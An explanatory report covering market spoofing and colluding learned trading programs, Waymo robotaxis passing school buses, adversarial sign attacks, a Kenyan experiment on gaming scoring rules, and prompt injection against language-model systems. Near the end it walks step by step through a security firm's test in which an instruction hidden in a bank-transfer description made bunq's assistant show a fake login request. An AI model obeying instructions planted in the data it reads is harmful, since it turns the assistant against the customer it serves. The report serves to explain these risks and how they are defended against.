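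A 7% fall in the S&P 500 now stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day. This happened four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. It's hard to tell how much the halts helped, because the news gave investors good reason to sell. A halt can also bring selling forward, because investors who expect one have a reason to sell before it begins. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had ended trading early on two days.

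None of these halts would stop an ordinary spoofer, who needs a price to move only slightly. Catching spoofers requires surveillance, which the exchange is better placed to do than other traders because it can see who placed each order. On the 12 days that the CFTC studied, Sarao made at least 60% of all changes to sell orders in the E-mini. The exchange therefore had the evidence in its own records, yet he traded for almost five years after the flash crash before anyone charged him. Congress had passed an explicit ban on spoofing in 2010, and it took effect in July 2011. The cases he later helped prosecutors build suggest that surveillance had missed other spoofers too, though nobody knows how many are still undetected.

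### Programs that learn to trade

US law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it. The CFTC's guidance, as Peterson quotes it, requires a state of mind "beyond recklessness". Sarao's emails to programmers made his intent fairly easy to prove. A program that learns by trial and error might find that placing and cancelling large orders is profitable, without being told to try it. Its owner might then have been careless without intending to spoof.

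Simulations suggest that learned programs can harm a market without being instructed to. In the working paper *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji let programs learn to trade through reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats whatever has earned it more. The programs came to avoid competing hard with each other and made more money than they would have in a competitive market. A regulator looking for an agreement or an incriminating email would find neither, because the programs never communicated. This behavior is collusion rather than spoofing, and a simulated market leaves out much of a real one.

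Spoofing can also mislead trading programs that learn from data. If sell orders usually outnumber buy orders before a price falls, a program trained on past order books will learn to sell when that pattern appears, and a spoofer can create it with false orders. Training on known cases of spoofing could make the program less likely to respond to false orders, but it might then react too slowly to a genuine seller. Outsiders have little evidence of how well firms handle this problem in live trading, because firms keep their programs secret. A firm can test its own program by replaying a past trading day with false orders added and measuring how much its decisions change. However, the replay leaves out how other traders would have reacted to the false orders, and spoofing depends on those reactions.

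## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and to stay stopped until the bus turns off its flashing red lights and folds in its stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from its side. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, repeatedly broke this rule in Austin, Texas. Waymo updated the software in November and told the federal regulator that the update fixed the fault. A year later, the regulator said that most of the incidents it had counted happened after the update.

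### What the car has to work out

To obey the rule, a driverless car must recognise a school bus and detect whether its lights are flashing or its arm is out, which another vehicle or a poor viewing angle can hide. It must also determine whether the rule applies, because the rule covers traffic in both directions on an undivided road, but many states exempt drivers on the far side of a median. The car then has to wait, perhaps for a minute or more, whereas at a stop sign a driver stops, checks and goes. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin school district, said that Waymo's cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

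Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. In a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on.

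Knight Capital's disaster began similarly, when a new release switched on abandoned code that had done no harm until then. Waymo could have tested the new predictions on their own and found them better on average than the old ones, but the danger came from how an older part of the software used them.

### From Atlanta to the recall query

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and down the bus's left side past the stop arm, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA, which regulates vehicle safety, opened an inquiry on 17 October after seeing a media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar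 incidents had probably happened before.

Korosec (2025) reports in *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* that Waymo said the Atlanta car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign. If so, fixing the prediction fault would not have helped that car. Waymo dates the first known case of that fault to the same day, but describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and does not name the city.

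In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing school buses more often and found the fault. The company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November it wrote to the Austin school district to say that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025), that the district's buses had recorded 19 violations since the school year began, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

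Those five violations are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars were still running the old software until 17 November. Waymo traced 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, but the violations continued. In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Hafezizadeh said there were two or three more violations afterwards. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations.

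A parking-lot test could not have shown much about how reliably the cars stop for school buses. A car that fails at one stopped bus in 100 still has a 60% chance of getting through 50 trials without a mistake. A quiet lot also lacks the traffic that the prediction software has to interpret.

On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had paused operations, had a fix and would file a recall. Waymo filed one on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. The recall did not change how the cars drove, because its remedy was the update Waymo had finished installing three weeks earlier. American manufacturers choose their own remedy for a defect, and NHTSA does not normally test it before they use it. The cameras Austin had fitted to all 519 of its school buses provided the first outside check on Waymo's fix.

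The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026, according to Education Week (2026). The board looks for the causes of accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot order a recall. It later added an incident in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first inquiry with a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of the cars Waymo owns (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025 (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant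 improvements and had "received no citations since March".

### Most incidents after the fix, but no citations since March

NHTSA found that the cars kept passing stopped school buses after the fix, but the fix may still have made incidents less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and roughly 35 school weeks followed before the recall query. If the fix had cut incidents from ten a week to three, there would still have been 90 before it and 105 after. Waymo's fleet also grew over the year, which would tend to increase the number of incidents.

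NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the agency's filing. Most of Austin's first 24 violations came before the update was complete, so the majority that NHTSA places after the update must include later incidents, incidents in other cities or cases that only Waymo had reported.

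Waymo's answer is also hard to judge, because a car gets a citation only if someone catches the violation and issues one. Austin has cameras on every bus, but reports in Atlanta depend on bystanders. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA's filing lists eight citations from Austin, although the district had counted 19 violations by November 2025.

Even so, if Waymo is right that its record has been clean since March, and its cars still drive near school buses as often as before, they have probably improved a great deal. At the previous autumn's rate of 1.5 violations a week, Austin's cameras would have recorded about 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. But the improvement came about four months after Waymo said it had finished the repair.

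### The remote assistant's wrong answer

At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction on an undivided road. The bus had its red lights on and two stop arms out, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for it.

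The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, an employee or contractor who advises driverless cars from a distance. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms.

In this case the car acted correctly until a remote assistant gave it false information, so even fully fixing the prediction fault would not have prevented the incident. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and it has not said what the assistant could see or how long they had to answer. Its published findings also do not show how often remote assistants were involved in the other incidents.

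The procedure looks risky, however. A single answer decided what the car did, even though a wrong "No" sent it past children boarding a bus and a wrong "Yes" would only have made it wait briefly. Waymo could require a second assistant to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, or keep the car stopped while its cameras detect a stop arm. A month earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what criteria the car or the assistant used to decide that the car could proceed. The Senate has since investigated driverless-car companies' use of remote assistants, according to School Bus Fleet.

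Five human drivers also passed the same bus that morning, four before the Waymo moved and one following it.

### A good average and a bad record at school buses

When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. That is a reduction of about 92%. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported the same reduction in a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, which covered 56.7 million driverless miles. They also found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. Waymo's safety page, with data to September 2025, extended the comparison to 127 million miles and reported 91% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

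Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crashes per mile with human crash rates in the same cities, adjusting for where Waymo's cars drive. Matching the kinds of crash is hard because companies must report even trivial bumps involving driverless cars, while people often don't tell the police about theirs. Only 22% of the reported crashes involving highly automated cars were serious enough that a reasonable person might have called the police. For crashes at least that serious, the rate for Waymo's driverless cars was 68% lower than for human drivers in the same areas and years.

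Some of the data still comes from Waymo alone. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from a research institute funded by car insurers, notes that companies do not have to disclose how many miles their cars drive. Waymo does so voluntarily. The results also depend on which human drivers Waymo is compared with, since taxi drivers may be safer than the average motorist. One report concluded that robotaxis in New York could cause more deaths and serious injuries than the for-hire cars they would replace, but the newsletter writer Miller says this conclusion is wrong. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* puts the reduction in danger at 80% to 90% across a wide range of measures. The exact figure is uncertain, but there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries per mile than ordinary drivers.

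Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, wrote *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* soon after the agency opened its investigation. He noted that two fixes had failed and asked why anyone should believe the next one would work. He also asked whether the fault was old, in which case Waymo had either missed it or failed to act, or new, in which case the miles that Waymo cites as proof of safety came from different software. Waymo says the fault was new, so the second criticism applies. Its cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, before the faulty release existed.

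Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars were "perhaps 10x worse" than people at stopping for school buses. The Austin figures allow a partial check. The district's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or about 3,500 in half a school year. Waymo's cars made 24 in roughly that time, or about one in 150. They therefore did worse than other drivers unless they made up at least one in 150 of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus. In a city the size of Austin, a few hundred robotaxis probably made up a much smaller share, even though each drives far more than a private car.

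Waymo said its November update had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations. Checking that claim requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars met and how many they passed. NHTSA asked for both numbers in December 2025, but Waymo does not appear to have published them. In an earlier post, *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman complained that Waymo had said in one statement only that it had "invested" in outperforming people, which readers could easily mistake for a claim that it had done so.

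Koopman also notes that a person who passed dozens of school buses would probably have lost their licence. This comparison is less fair, because Waymo's software drives two million miles a week, as much as nearly 8,000 typical Americans, who would also commit some violations. But the comparison is still useful, because drivers who get a ticket tend to change. Koopman cites a repeat rate of only 2% among Austin drivers caught by the bus cameras. A citation for one Waymo car improves nothing until the company corrects the software that all its cars share.

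Both sides can be right about the numbers. Suppose that over a certain distance, human drivers would have 400 injury crashes and illegally pass 100 stopped school buses, while a robotaxi fleet has 80 injury crashes and passes 1,000 buses. If one pass in 1,000 injures a child, the fleet's total rises from 80 to 81. It is still about 80% safer overall, although it is ten times worse at stopping for school buses. An average per mile mostly measures common situations, and no number of ordinary miles will reveal much about a rare one. Waymo's filing reports no collisions from the fault, so the school-bus incidents it describes add nothing to the company's injury statistics.

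A reader of Koopman's post made a good case for tolerance. If driverless cars prevent many deaths but do worse in a few rare situations, the tradeoff may be worth it, especially since most people break traffic rules every day. Koopman replied that the net effect won't be known for years, and that until then the public will judge robotaxis incident by incident. He seems right about the public, but that doesn't answer the reader's moral argument.

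The tradeoff was also narrower than this exchange suggests. Taking every Waymo off the road for eight hours each school day would have put some passengers into cars with human drivers, who have more crashes. But Koopman lists smaller measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or avoiding school buses by using the online tracking that some bus services offer. Waymo's good average record is a reason to keep its robotaxis running, but a weak reason to reject precautions that would have affected only a small part of their driving.

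The evidence on Waymo's validation is mixed, because the company was better at finding the fault than at checking the fix. Its monitoring picked up the fault within days of the wide release, and its engineers found the cause within weeks. But Waymo told the school district on the day it began installing updates that they were already in place, and it kept its normal service running while new violations came in. If the company carries out its reported plan to expand to 20,000 cars, the same failure rate would produce about five times as many illegal passes.

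### Cones, mass bookings and altered signs

Outsiders do interfere with robotaxis, though none caused the school-bus incidents. In the summer of 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars belonging to Waymo and its rival Cruise. The cars stopped until someone removed the cones, and the group's members needed no knowledge of the software to do this. The group wanted to draw attention to what it saw as a hazard. SlashGear's *Are Waymo Robotaxis Putting School Children At Risk?* describes its tactics as part of a wider local campaign that includes the Teamsters union.

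Outsiders can also disrupt a taxi service by booking rides they don't intend to take. In 2025 the programmer Riley Walz described a prank in which about 50 people ordered Waymos to the same dead-end street in San Francisco at once. The cars arrived, nobody got in, and Waymo suspended pickups nearby until morning. In Moscow in September 2022, someone used false orders to send dozens of Yandex taxis to one avenue, which caused a traffic jam. Those taxis had human drivers, so having a person at the wheel does not protect against false orders that deceive the dispatch software.

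Altering what a car sees takes more skill, and most of the evidence comes from experiments. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put stickers on a stop sign and photographed it in a laboratory and from a moving car. Researchers at the security company McAfee (2020) put a small piece of tape on a speed limit sign. Ben Nassi and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, briefly showed a stop sign in a video advertisement on a roadside screen. Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several published attacks against the sign-recognition features of cars on sale. Luis Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested prompt injection by placing printed commands in view of driving software built on a language model.

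| Experiment | System | Result | Commercial car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt | Research sign classifier | Read "stop" as a speed limit in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames | No |
| McAfee | Camera system in 2016 Teslas | Read 35 mph as 85, and cruise control began to speed up; a demonstration, not a measured rate | Yes |
| Nassi | Tesla's driver assistance | Car stopped for the image; a demonstration | Yes |
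| Wang | Sign recognition in several makes | 100% on one function, but much lower overall | Yes |
| Burbano | DriveLM, a research driving model | About 82% | No |

The results from commercial cars are less alarming than the laboratory ones. Wang and colleagues found that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, so an attacker has to fool them from the first sighting onwards. McAfee's tape did not fool a newer version of the camera, and the camera's maker argued that a person could have misread the sign too. None of these experiments tested a Waymo, which also uses laser sensors, radar and detailed maps. A map can show a stop sign at a junction even if someone has defaced the sign, but it cannot show a school bus's stop arm, which appears wherever the bus stops.

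Three of the experiments made software misread a sign or follow a false command, so that a car might speed or fail to stop. Nassi's experiment and the cones instead made cars stop when they should have kept going. Engineers usually treat stopping as the safe response when a driverless car is unsure, but some outsiders want the car to stop. In September 2024, two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo to harass the woman inside, and the car stayed put. A stopped car can also block an ambulance. San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of cases of driverless cars getting in its crews' way in 2023.

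Stopping many cars at once could also overwhelm the people who help them get moving again. This happened by accident on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some first sent a request for confirmation to a remote assistant. Waymo said the surge in requests caused delays and added to the congestion. Someone could cause the same problem deliberately by creating enough situations in which cars request confirmation at the same time.

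Making the cars less likely to stop would weaken these attacks, but it would also make the cars more dangerous to people who have good reason to be in the road. Waymo had already added a feature to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, and that feature caused them to pass the stopped school buses.

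## A field experiment in Kenya on people who adapt to a scoring rule

People who are scored on their own behaviour can change their scores by behaving differently. Phone-based lenders in Kenya score applicants partly on how they use their phones, and around the time of the experiment 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Aid programmes also use observable behaviour and possessions to identify poor households whose income nobody can check.

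*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes an experiment that paid people in Nairobi according to scores computed from their phone use. The experiment tested whether a scoring rule could stay accurate when people knew it and had a reason to game it. The 2025 revision, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, covers more of the tested scores and replaces the earlier figures.

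### The app and the weekly payments

The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to put an app on the phones of 1,557 adults. The app recorded more than 1,000 features, or measured behaviours, such as the number of calls made and the battery level, but not the content of calls or messages. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to what their phone use suggested about them.

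Each week the app offered a "challenge", which took one of three forms:

- In control weeks, participants received the same payment however they used their phones. This showed their natural behaviour.
- In single-behaviour weeks, the app paid a randomly chosen amount for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This showed how easily people could change it.
- In score weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they had a certain trait, such as a high income.

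The score weeks ran from November 2019 to January 2020. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a standard rule or a "robust" one designed to withstand gaming. They also randomly chose which participants saw the formula and a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn. The others knew only the trait and the maximum payment.

### How far people shift, and why it matters

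In the researchers' model, a person weighs the reward for changing a feature against the trouble of changing it. If the rule gives the feature a weight *w*, and the person's cost is *c*, then shifting the feature by *s* brings:

reward = w × s

cost = ½ × c × s²

The squared term makes each extra unit harder than the last. The next unit costs about c × s and earns w, so the person stops when the two are equal:

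s = w ÷ c

Suppose the score is twice the feature, and two applicants adapt to it. The applicant with a cost of 1 shifts the feature by 2, and the applicant with a cost of 4 shifts it by 0.5.

| | Cost | Natural feature | Feature after adapting | Natural score | Score after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 4 | 10 | 10.5 | 20 | 21 |
| Brian | 1 | 9 | 11 | 18 | 22 |

Brian overtakes Amina although nothing relevant about either of them has changed. If both had a cost of 1, both scores would rise by 4, and the lender could subtract 4 from everyone to get the natural scores back. With unequal costs, subtracting the same amount from everyone doesn't restore the order. The lender could correct each score separately if it knew each applicant's cost, but Brian has no reason to reveal that he finds the system easy to game.

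Equal shifts still waste effort, because everyone works to raise a score that the lender then marks down. Unequal shifts can occasionally help the lender, because adapting is a useful signal if the people who adapt most easily are also the ones the lender wants to find.

### Building adaptation into the rule

A standard method chooses the weight that best predicts the right score from natural behaviour. The robust method chooses the weight that will predict best after people have responded to it. For one feature, with *a* as a constant added to every score, the two methods minimise the average of:

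standard: [right score − a − w × natural feature]²

robust: [right score − a − w × (natural feature + w ÷ c)]²

In the robust version, raising the weight also increases the distortion. Suppose the right score is exactly twice the natural feature, which has a variance of 1 across applicants. Half the applicants have an adaptation cost of 1 and half have a cost of 4, regardless of their natural feature. With a weight of 2, adapting raises scores by 4 in the first group and by 1 in the second. Subtracting the average rise of 2.5 leaves each score 1.5 too high or too low, which gives a mean squared error of 2.25.

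The best weight in this example is 4/3. With that weight, adapting leaves errors of only about 0.67 in either direction. The lower weight also understates real differences between applicants, but the mean squared error from both sources is only 0.89. If nobody adapted, however, the standard rule would make no errors, while the robust one would have a mean squared error of about 1.68, mostly because its constant would still subtract an average rise of 1.11 that never happened.

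With several features, the method also moves weight from behaviours that are easy to change to harder ones. The researchers estimated the cost of changing a behaviour by dividing the payment for it by the shift the payment produced. They could not see each person's cost when computing a score, so the robust rule used the estimated spread of costs.

Paying people one cent more per text sent led them to send about 25 more texts a week, though this estimate is rough (standard error 16). The same incentive for calling more people during working hours raised the number called by an average of only 0.5. Participants could change outgoing texts and calls more easily than incoming ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found changing behaviour twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Self-reported technical skill explained little of this difference, so a lender could not easily have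 told who would game its score.

For the income score, the two rules paid as follows.

| Behaviour | Standard rule, US cents per action | Robust rule, US cents per action |
|---|---|---|
| Call made | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Text sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Text received | +0.07 | 0 |
| Text sent or received, 6–10 p.m. | 0 | −0.12 |

The robust rule mostly cut the penalty for sending texts, which people could avoid by sending fewer.

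A simpler defence is to drop every feature that people can easily change, but this also discards useful information. Companies more often retrain their rules on recent behaviour. Once people inflate a feature, it predicts poorly and retraining lowers its weight. People then stop inflating it, so it looks useful again and the next round restores the weight. In one of the researchers' simulations, the rule was still swinging back and forth after a thousand rounds. In another, based on the Kenyan data, retraining nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse.

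The operator must also resist changing the robust rule. Once people have adapted to it, the operator could predict better in the short run by putting more weight on the data, but that would encourage more gaming. In *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik distinguish operators that can commit to a rule, such as a government targeting aid, from those in competitive markets, such as lenders. A lender that put less weight on the data might lose good borrowers to its rivals.

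### Results with and without disclosure

People who did not know the rule often guessed wrong. Across all the scores, only 39% of their estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75% for people who had seen it. When trying to look like high earners, uninformed participants sent an average of 12.5 more texts a week, although texting lowered their score, while informed participants sent 17.5 fewer. These individual estimates are imprecise, but the overall pattern suggests that people who had seen the rule understood it and used it.

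The researchers measured accuracy by comparing each payment with the one the person's actual trait called for. They squared the differences, averaged them and took the square root.

| Typical payment error, all scores | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control-week behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Score weeks, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Score weeks, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

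Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule at the same time limited the increase to 9.3%. When both rules were disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% smaller than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For the income score alone, the difference was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

The control-week row shows that vetting a score on ordinary past data can mislead. Such a test would have favoured the standard rule, which did clearly worse once people knew how it worked.

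The scores predicted income poorly even before anyone gamed them. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. The robust method limits the harm from gaming, but it cannot make phone use a good predictor of income.

The 11% advantage may also be larger than it would be for other scores. According to Björkegren and colleagues' 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the researchers favoured traits for which the two rules differed enough to compare. This was a sensible way to test the method on a limited budget, but it tends to select scores that are easy to game. A server failure and an app flaw also disrupted data collection, and the researchers had to discard one week of data.

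The model was better at designing a rule than at predicting the damage from gaming. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, far above the actual $4.64. For the robust rule it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. The researchers suggest that the cost estimates may not need to be precise, as long as they steer the rule away from weights that encourage a lot of gaming.

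### What secrecy gains and costs

Keeping the standard rule secret avoided that 23% increase in error, so companies have good reason to want secrecy. But secrecy can fail without warning. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who, without being shown the formula, used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) note in *Strategic Classification* that outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions.

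Even an operator that plans to keep its rule secret has a reason to make it robust, because the rule could leak and robustness adds little error. The robust rule's error was only 2% higher on control-week behaviour and slightly lower in the weeks when the score was secret, though the second difference could be chance.

Secrecy also harms honest people. They cannot challenge wrong data, and they may waste effort on changes that lower their scores, as the participants who sent extra texts did. The experiment compared only full disclosure with almost none. A lender could instead show applicants the data it holds on them but not the weights. Applicants could then correct errors, and anyone trying to game the score would get less help than under full disclosure. The experiment did not measure how much this would reduce accuracy.

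Disclosure is hard to reverse, so an operator would want to know beforehand how much it would raise the error. The model, using data from only the control and single-behaviour weeks, predicted that disclosing the robust rule would raise the error by 9.8%, close to the 9.3% the researchers found.

### Who pays when the test gets harder

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. In Hardt and colleagues' version, a player called Jury publishes a rule *f* that accepts people (+1) or rejects them (−1). A player called Contestant, whose true features are *x*, can change them to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), and chooses:

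Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

Jury wants the decision on the altered features to match the correct decision on the true ones, *h*(*x*), as often as possible:

Jury's payoff = probability that h(x) = f(Δ(x))

Going from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so Contestant changes only if that costs less than 2.

Hardt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a school that admits children partly on the number of books at home, which predicts success until parents start buying books for show. Suppose children from homes with more than 100 books do better, and families are willing to buy up to 39 books to get a child admitted. If the school asks for just over 100 books, a family with 70 will buy the rest. If the school asks for 140, only families that already had more than 100 will reach the target, and the school makes no mistakes.

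But a family with 110 books, which qualified all along, now has to buy 30 more at a cost of 1.5. If each book is twice as great a burden for a poorer family, as it might be, the 30 books would cost that family 3. That is more than a place is worth, so the family would give up and the school would reject a child it should have accepted.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Dragan and colleagues (2018) define "social burden" as the effort or money qualified people must spend to be accepted. They proved that, in their model, this burden rises whenever an institution gains by adjusting its rule against gaming, and that the harm can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. This is a serious objection to judging a robust rule only by the operator's accuracy.

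The work of Milli and colleagues applies less directly to the Kenyan rules because they studied stricter cut-offs for acceptance, whereas the Kenyan method often reduces the reward for changing a feature. In the earlier example, lowering the weight from 2 to 4/3 cuts the average cost of adapting from 1.25 to 0.56. People who find it hard to adapt still get scores that are too low, but the error is smaller. Björkegren and colleagues also show how an operator can add people's costs to the quantity that the rule minimises, and *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) offers a training method that lets an operator trade some accuracy for better social outcomes.

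Finding the best rule can be difficult. Hardt and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about how hard it is for people to change their features, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can always find even a rule that small changes would not improve. These results concern worst cases, but the Kenyan rules used at most three features each, so the researchers could try every combination.

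### When adapting is an improvement

Making more phone calls does not raise anyone's income, so nearly all the adapting in the income challenge was gaming. With other scores, the behaviour that raises the score also changes what the score is meant to predict. For example, a student who studies for an exam raises her mark by learning the subject. Björkegren and colleagues deliberately left such cases out of their model.

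Some borrowers respond to a credit score by becoming better able to repay, while others only raise their score, and the two can be hard to tell apart. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed qualifying for bigger digital loans among their top five reasons for saving in mobile accounts. These savings give a borrower a reserve to repay from if she keeps them, but if she withdraws them after applying, she has only gamed the score.

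The Kenyan method would not distinguish between these borrowers. It measures how easily people change a behaviour and treats each person's correct score as fixed, so it could lower the weight on saving because people respond to the incentive. A lender could test whether the response is an improvement by rewarding saving among a random group of borrowers and checking whether they repay more often than the rest. Kleinberg and Raghavan, among others, have studied how to design rules that encourage useful effort as well as resist changes in behaviour.

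### How far the findings apply

Field evidence on robust rules is still limited. Björkegren and colleagues believe theirs was the first experiment to use such rules with real people who had a reason to game them. Their 2025 revision and 2026 appendix improve the analysis, but the data come from 2019 and early 2020.

The stakes were small, with payments averaging about $3.50 to $4 a week when the scoring rule was disclosed. That is not far below the typical Kenyan digital loan of $4.80, and participants did not have to repay it, so the incentives were realistic for tiny loans. The results are a weaker guide to behaviour when a mortgage or a monthly benefit is at stake, because people would put in more effort. Each score challenge lasted a week, and the score weeks covered about two months. When participants joined, the researchers discussed ways of changing phone behaviour with them, to imitate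 what people might learn over a longer period. Even so, participants had little time to discover tricks or pass them on.

Many operators would find it impractical to measure costs the same way. The researchers also asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by their answers correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a robust rule built on these guesses still did better than the standard rule for income, but not for a score meant to predict intelligence.

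The experiment's biggest gap is that it did not test organised groups, since participants acted individually on their own phones. In Colombia, according to a study that Björkegren and colleagues cite, local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for social programmes. The resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Once a group works out a trick, every member can use it. The same is true of gangs that file claims under stolen names, like those that hit Michigan. If someone sold an app that sent texts automatically, sending them would take buyers almost no effort, and a rule based on the effort required before the app would give texts too much weight.

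## Language-model systems that read text written by outsiders

People in the Kenyan experiment had to change how they used their phones for a week to raise their scores. When a language model makes or shapes the decision, an outsider may only have to write a sentence. Companies use these models to sort email, screen job applications and answer bank customers, and much of what the models read comes from people who would gain from a particular answer. In large public competitions, attackers have made every model tested follow instructions planted in text at least some of the time. There is much less evidence that criminals have profited from such attacks.

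### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

A conventional program keeps its instructions separate from its data. Robodebt's software treated the income field as a sum of money, so nothing typed there could have changed how it calculated a debt. A language model receives both instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. When a customer asks a bank's assistant about recent payments, the surrounding software combines the bank's instructions, the customer's question and the payment records, and the model predicts what text should come next.

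Developers mark where each part of the input begins and train the model to give the operator's instructions priority. But the markers are in the same sequence as the text they separate, and the model learns the priority from examples, with no separate mechanism to enforce it. The model usually follows this priority, but it can fail to when an outsider's text looks enough like a real instruction or fits closely enough with the task.

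Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately. A language model has no separate channel for data and processes a customer's letter the same way it processes its instructions.

Prompt injection can be direct, where the attacker types an instruction into a conversation with the model, or indirect, where the attacker leaves it in an email, web page or document that the model will read while working for someone else. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, begins a report on indirect attacks by asking AI agents not to follow the examples in it. This request would work only if the model treats text on a web page as an instruction, which is the weakness that indirect attacks exploit.

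The damage an injection can do depends on what happens to the model's output. A model that only summarises can mislead its reader, but an agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as an email account or a payment card, may act before anyone has read its output.

### The two-cent transfer at bunq

The digital bank bunq has more than 20 million customers and an AI assistant that answers questions about their accounts. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe how their security firm, Blue41, turned that assistant against the person using it:

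1. The tester sent €0.02 to the target's account, with an instruction in the description field of the transfer.
2. The account holder asked the assistant a routine question, such as what the recent transactions were.
3. The assistant fetched the records, including the tester's description, and passed them to the language model.
4. The model followed the instruction and showed the account holder a false request from the bank to log in again.

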